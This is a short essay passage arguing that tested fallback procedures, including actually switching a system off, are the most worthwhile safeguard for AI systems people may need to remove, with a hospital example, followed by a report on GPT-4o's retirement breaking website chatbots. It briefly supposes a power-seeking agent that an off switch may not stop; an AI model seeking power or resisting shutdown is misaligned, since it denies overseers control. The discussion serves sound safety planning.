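Tested fallback procedures are probably the most worthwhile safeguard, because people need them for any system they might have to remove, whether or not it seeks power. An off switch is of little use against a power-seeking agent if the hospital that depends on the agent cannot function for an afternoon without it. A test has to include switching the system off, since a written plan can go out of date without anyone noticing. Testing will delay some rosters and annoy some staff, and in a hospital it could endanger patients, so managers would have to start with small parts of the system at quiet times.

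The retirement of GPT-4o will force such a test on many small organisations. Digital Matters warns that a chatbot or search tool added to a website a year or two ago may still use the model, because people seldom recheck the settings, and that it could stop working on 14 January. It advises organisations to search for the model's name now and switch before the holidays.
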